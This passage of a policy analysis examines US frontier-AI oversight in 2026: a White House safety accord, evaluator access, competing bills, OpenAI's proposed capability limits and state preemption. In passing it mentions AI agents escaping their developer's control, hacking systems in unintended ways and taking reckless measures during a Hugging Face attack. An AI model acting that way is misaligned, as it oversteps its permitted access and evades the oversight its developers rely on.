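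The states wanted Congress to set a national minimum standard for AI, let them enforce it, and let them set stricter standards of their own.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

The White House had already become more involved with frontier models over the summer. In June, Trump ordered agencies to set up voluntary reviews of models before their public release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). The government kept its rulebook private, which annoyed smaller developers, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

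Also in June, Anthropic cut off access to two of its models because of US export controls. It restored access on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* So the federal government can sometimes take a model off the market without a safety law, though export controls are a clumsy way to do it.

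On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company agreed to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
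2. empower an internal team to check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls;
4. designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

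Administration officials and the companies set dates on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

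The dates may give the accord a little unintended legal force. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, so a company that falsely claimed to have hired one could face a deception case from a state attorney general. A company that admitted missing the deadline would probably face only embarrassment.

The January standards are internal, so each company writes its own. A company whose filter stops 97% of harmful requests, as in the earlier example, could set its minimum at 97%, and the auditor would find the filter "operating as intended". If the company set the minimum at 99%, the auditor would report the failure to the board committee, which is supposed to have it fixed. The four commitments don't require the model to stay off the market in the meantime.

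### Who chooses the auditors, and who reads their reports

The government neither appoints the auditors nor prescribes a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can choose its own auditor and will presumably pay for the audit, since the accord provides no other funding. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government.

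Much therefore depends on the committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee might fill this role, although most of its known members also sit on the company's board. At Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, a committee could be independent of management but still consist of directors whom Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk can replace.

Before the White House set its deadlines, Anthropic and OpenAI had given some outsiders more access than the accord requires. In October, Anthropic announced that six people from the evaluator METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. It gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

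In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The four organisations may catch different problems, but an evaluator whose scope covers deception might never see the logs that show an agent escaping. METR's staff at Anthropic seem better placed to follow an unexpected clue. A delay could also make a report much less useful. If an evaluator found a way round the filter a week before launch and agreed to wait two months, customers would use the model for weeks before they could read about the problem.

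Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Both work on site, but METR's staff have less power. A bank cannot remove its examiners, and their agency can order it to change its practices. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, and they can report anything alarming they find but have no power to stop it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection and competition law, can investigate an AI company without being invited. It has sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic as part of its inquiry into the industry, and it can ask a judge to enforce a demand for records. Its investigators could therefore see things that a company would rather keep from its auditor. But the FTC cannot refuse to license a model, and it could change a company's safety practices only after showing that they were unfair, deceptive or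 anticompetitive. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC.

### Three bills and Anthropic's draft

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

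Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan revised it in November, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Anthropic showed a few congressional offices its own draft bill, which Politico published in October.

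| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | The developer, subject to federal minimum requirements for its framework | A federal regulator sets up the evaluations that a model must pass | The federal government | The developer |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | The regulator, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
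| What the government must show | An imminent catastrophic risk | No emergency, because the developer needs approval first | Unacceptable danger, or a serious and immediate danger for an emergency order | An imminent catastrophic risk from one of three causes |
| Effect on state law | Overrides only weaker laws | Leaves stronger laws in place | Leaves stronger laws in place | Overrides state frontier safety laws |

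The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders suspending a model's development, release or internal use after finding a present or impending catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The bill uses the same casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk as SB 53. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

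In ordinary times, outside organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would check whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test leaves a lot of room for judgement. A model that might cure a common cancer could pass with a filter that is 97% effective, while a slightly better chatbot might need one that is 99.9% effective.

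Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge to block a model, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. As Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

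The critics' best point is that the Commerce Department could never raise the standard. The draft would not let the department define a safe model or a competent evaluator, and it would override the state laws that might otherwise do so, leaving only Congress able to tighten the rules.

Anthropic's reluctance to trust officials with more power is easier to understand, because by October the Pentagon had blacklisted the company and export controls had forced two of its models offline. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, said it might make sense to weaken rulemaking and shutdown powers if you feared that a president would abuse them against a particular company, but he still thought the bill should have gone further than FRONTIER. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from a vindictive official,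 and Congress could keep that protection and also tell the judge to weigh the danger to the public.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and promised to revise the wording, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wanted to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down.

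The Hugging Face attack tests the four proposals. Baker Botts points out that no incident disclosed by the leading labs had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Both FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft cover future risk, so the government could have argued that the next attack might be much worse, but that case would have been hard to make in early July. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so it would not have covered the unreleased research model that did most of the damage. The SAFE AI Act would have had the best chance of preventing the attack, because it would put government evaluators inside the company to test models before internal use as well as release, and they might have asked about the agents' message board in May.

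The SAFE draft also goes furthest on the speed of development. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could also require a specified amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, so Hugging Face might have had a simpler claim.

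Most of the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the emergency powers would begin almost at once. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give officials 180 days to write the main rules and developers a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. The MONITOR Act's regulator would need staff and tests before it could approve anything. Anthropic's draft would need less preparation, because the government would do less. OpenAI went through three versions of Astra between September and November 2026, so any of these timetables could leave several generations of models uncovered.

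None of the proposals is likely to pass quickly. Trump opposes new legislation, and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override a Trump veto, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

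Federal proposals to preempt state AI laws have narrowed considerably since the 2025 moratorium, though. Trahan and Obernolte's first draft, in June 2026, offered federal rules in exchange for three years of preemption of state laws on how companies develop models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. By July, their bill preempted only state rules on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. By December, none of the three main bills would have overridden a stronger state law.

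### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its training delay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future" (quoted in Hashim et al.). They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed a limit, and the limits would rise over time.

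An agreement of this kind needs a measurement that every company accepts. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it had eight equally likely options. Developers might agree, for instance, that no model would score below six on a secret collection of documents until outside testers had approved the safeguards.

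Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A developer could stop at a perplexity of six and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, to make it far better at hacking. Kaplan warned that the limit would push companies towards more of this training. That would be unfortunate, because the attorneys general blamed reinforcement learning in their letter for teaching agents to take reckless measures.

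Competition law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who jointly promise not to build a better product are restricting competition. Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers had to avoid competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that a defendant could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

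OpenAI could answer that its proposal is closer to an industry safety standard, which judges often allow if it has a sound technical basis and does not exclude rivals unfairly. Carmakers can agree on how to test brakes, for example. By this reasoning, a shared test for dangerous capabilities would probably be lawful, and a shared list of safeguards might be too. An agreement to cap how strong a model any company may train is much riskier legally, especially if the leading developers set the cap just above their own models and just below what a newcomer needs to compete.

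The companies could avoid most of the antitrust risk by involving the government. They are free to lobby together for a legal limit, and the SAFE draft would let CAISI require one. Congress could also grant an antitrust exemption, as it did for companies that share information about cyber threats. The Defense Production Act already lets a president approve some voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Encouragement from the White House without such formal approval would not protect them. Each company can also slow down alone, as Anthropic did, but its rivals may not follow.

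### One national standard or many enforcers?

The usual argument for a single standard is that complying with different state laws is expensive. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act quoted by Capitol Releases wanted uniform rules "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". The expense is a serious concern for a startup that can't afford a lawyer in every state, but a much smaller one for frontier developers. New York copied California's thresholds, and a company can meet both states' reporting deadlines by meeting New York's shorter one. The cost would rise if states began to require different tests of the same model or conflicting safeguards.

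Expertise is a better reason for federal standards. The federal government can hire specialists in biological weapons, show them classified intelligence and negotiate with China. Fifty states would compete for the same few evaluators. Leaving the job to the states also raises a democratic objection. If California blocks a model that companies cannot easily withhold from just one state, it also decides for people in Ohio, who cannot vote for California's governor. Cimino compared AI to nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, where federal rules displace many state ones.

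The case for having many enforcers is that a single one may refuse to act. All three bills would depend heavily on the Commerce Department, whose leaders answer to a president who wants the industry to police itself. Schiff argued in October that the profit motive and competition make self-policing insufficient, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A different president might be too harsh, or harsh only towards companies that had criticised the administration. State attorneys general answer to different voters, and several had subpoenaed OpenAI within about three months of the Hugging Face attack.

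Congress could set a single standard and still let states enforce it. The July version of FRONTIER would have let state attorneys general who opted in seek federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Under the June draft, the federal government could have frozen a state's lawsuit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. An administration friendly to the developer could have filed a weak case and settled it cheaply.

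LawAI thought Congress should not pass the June draft as written, but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The later bills move in that direction. A federal minimum that states can enforce and exceed would use the federal government's expertise without relying entirely on its willingness to act. Companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, and whether that burden is justified depends on how well those rules are written.
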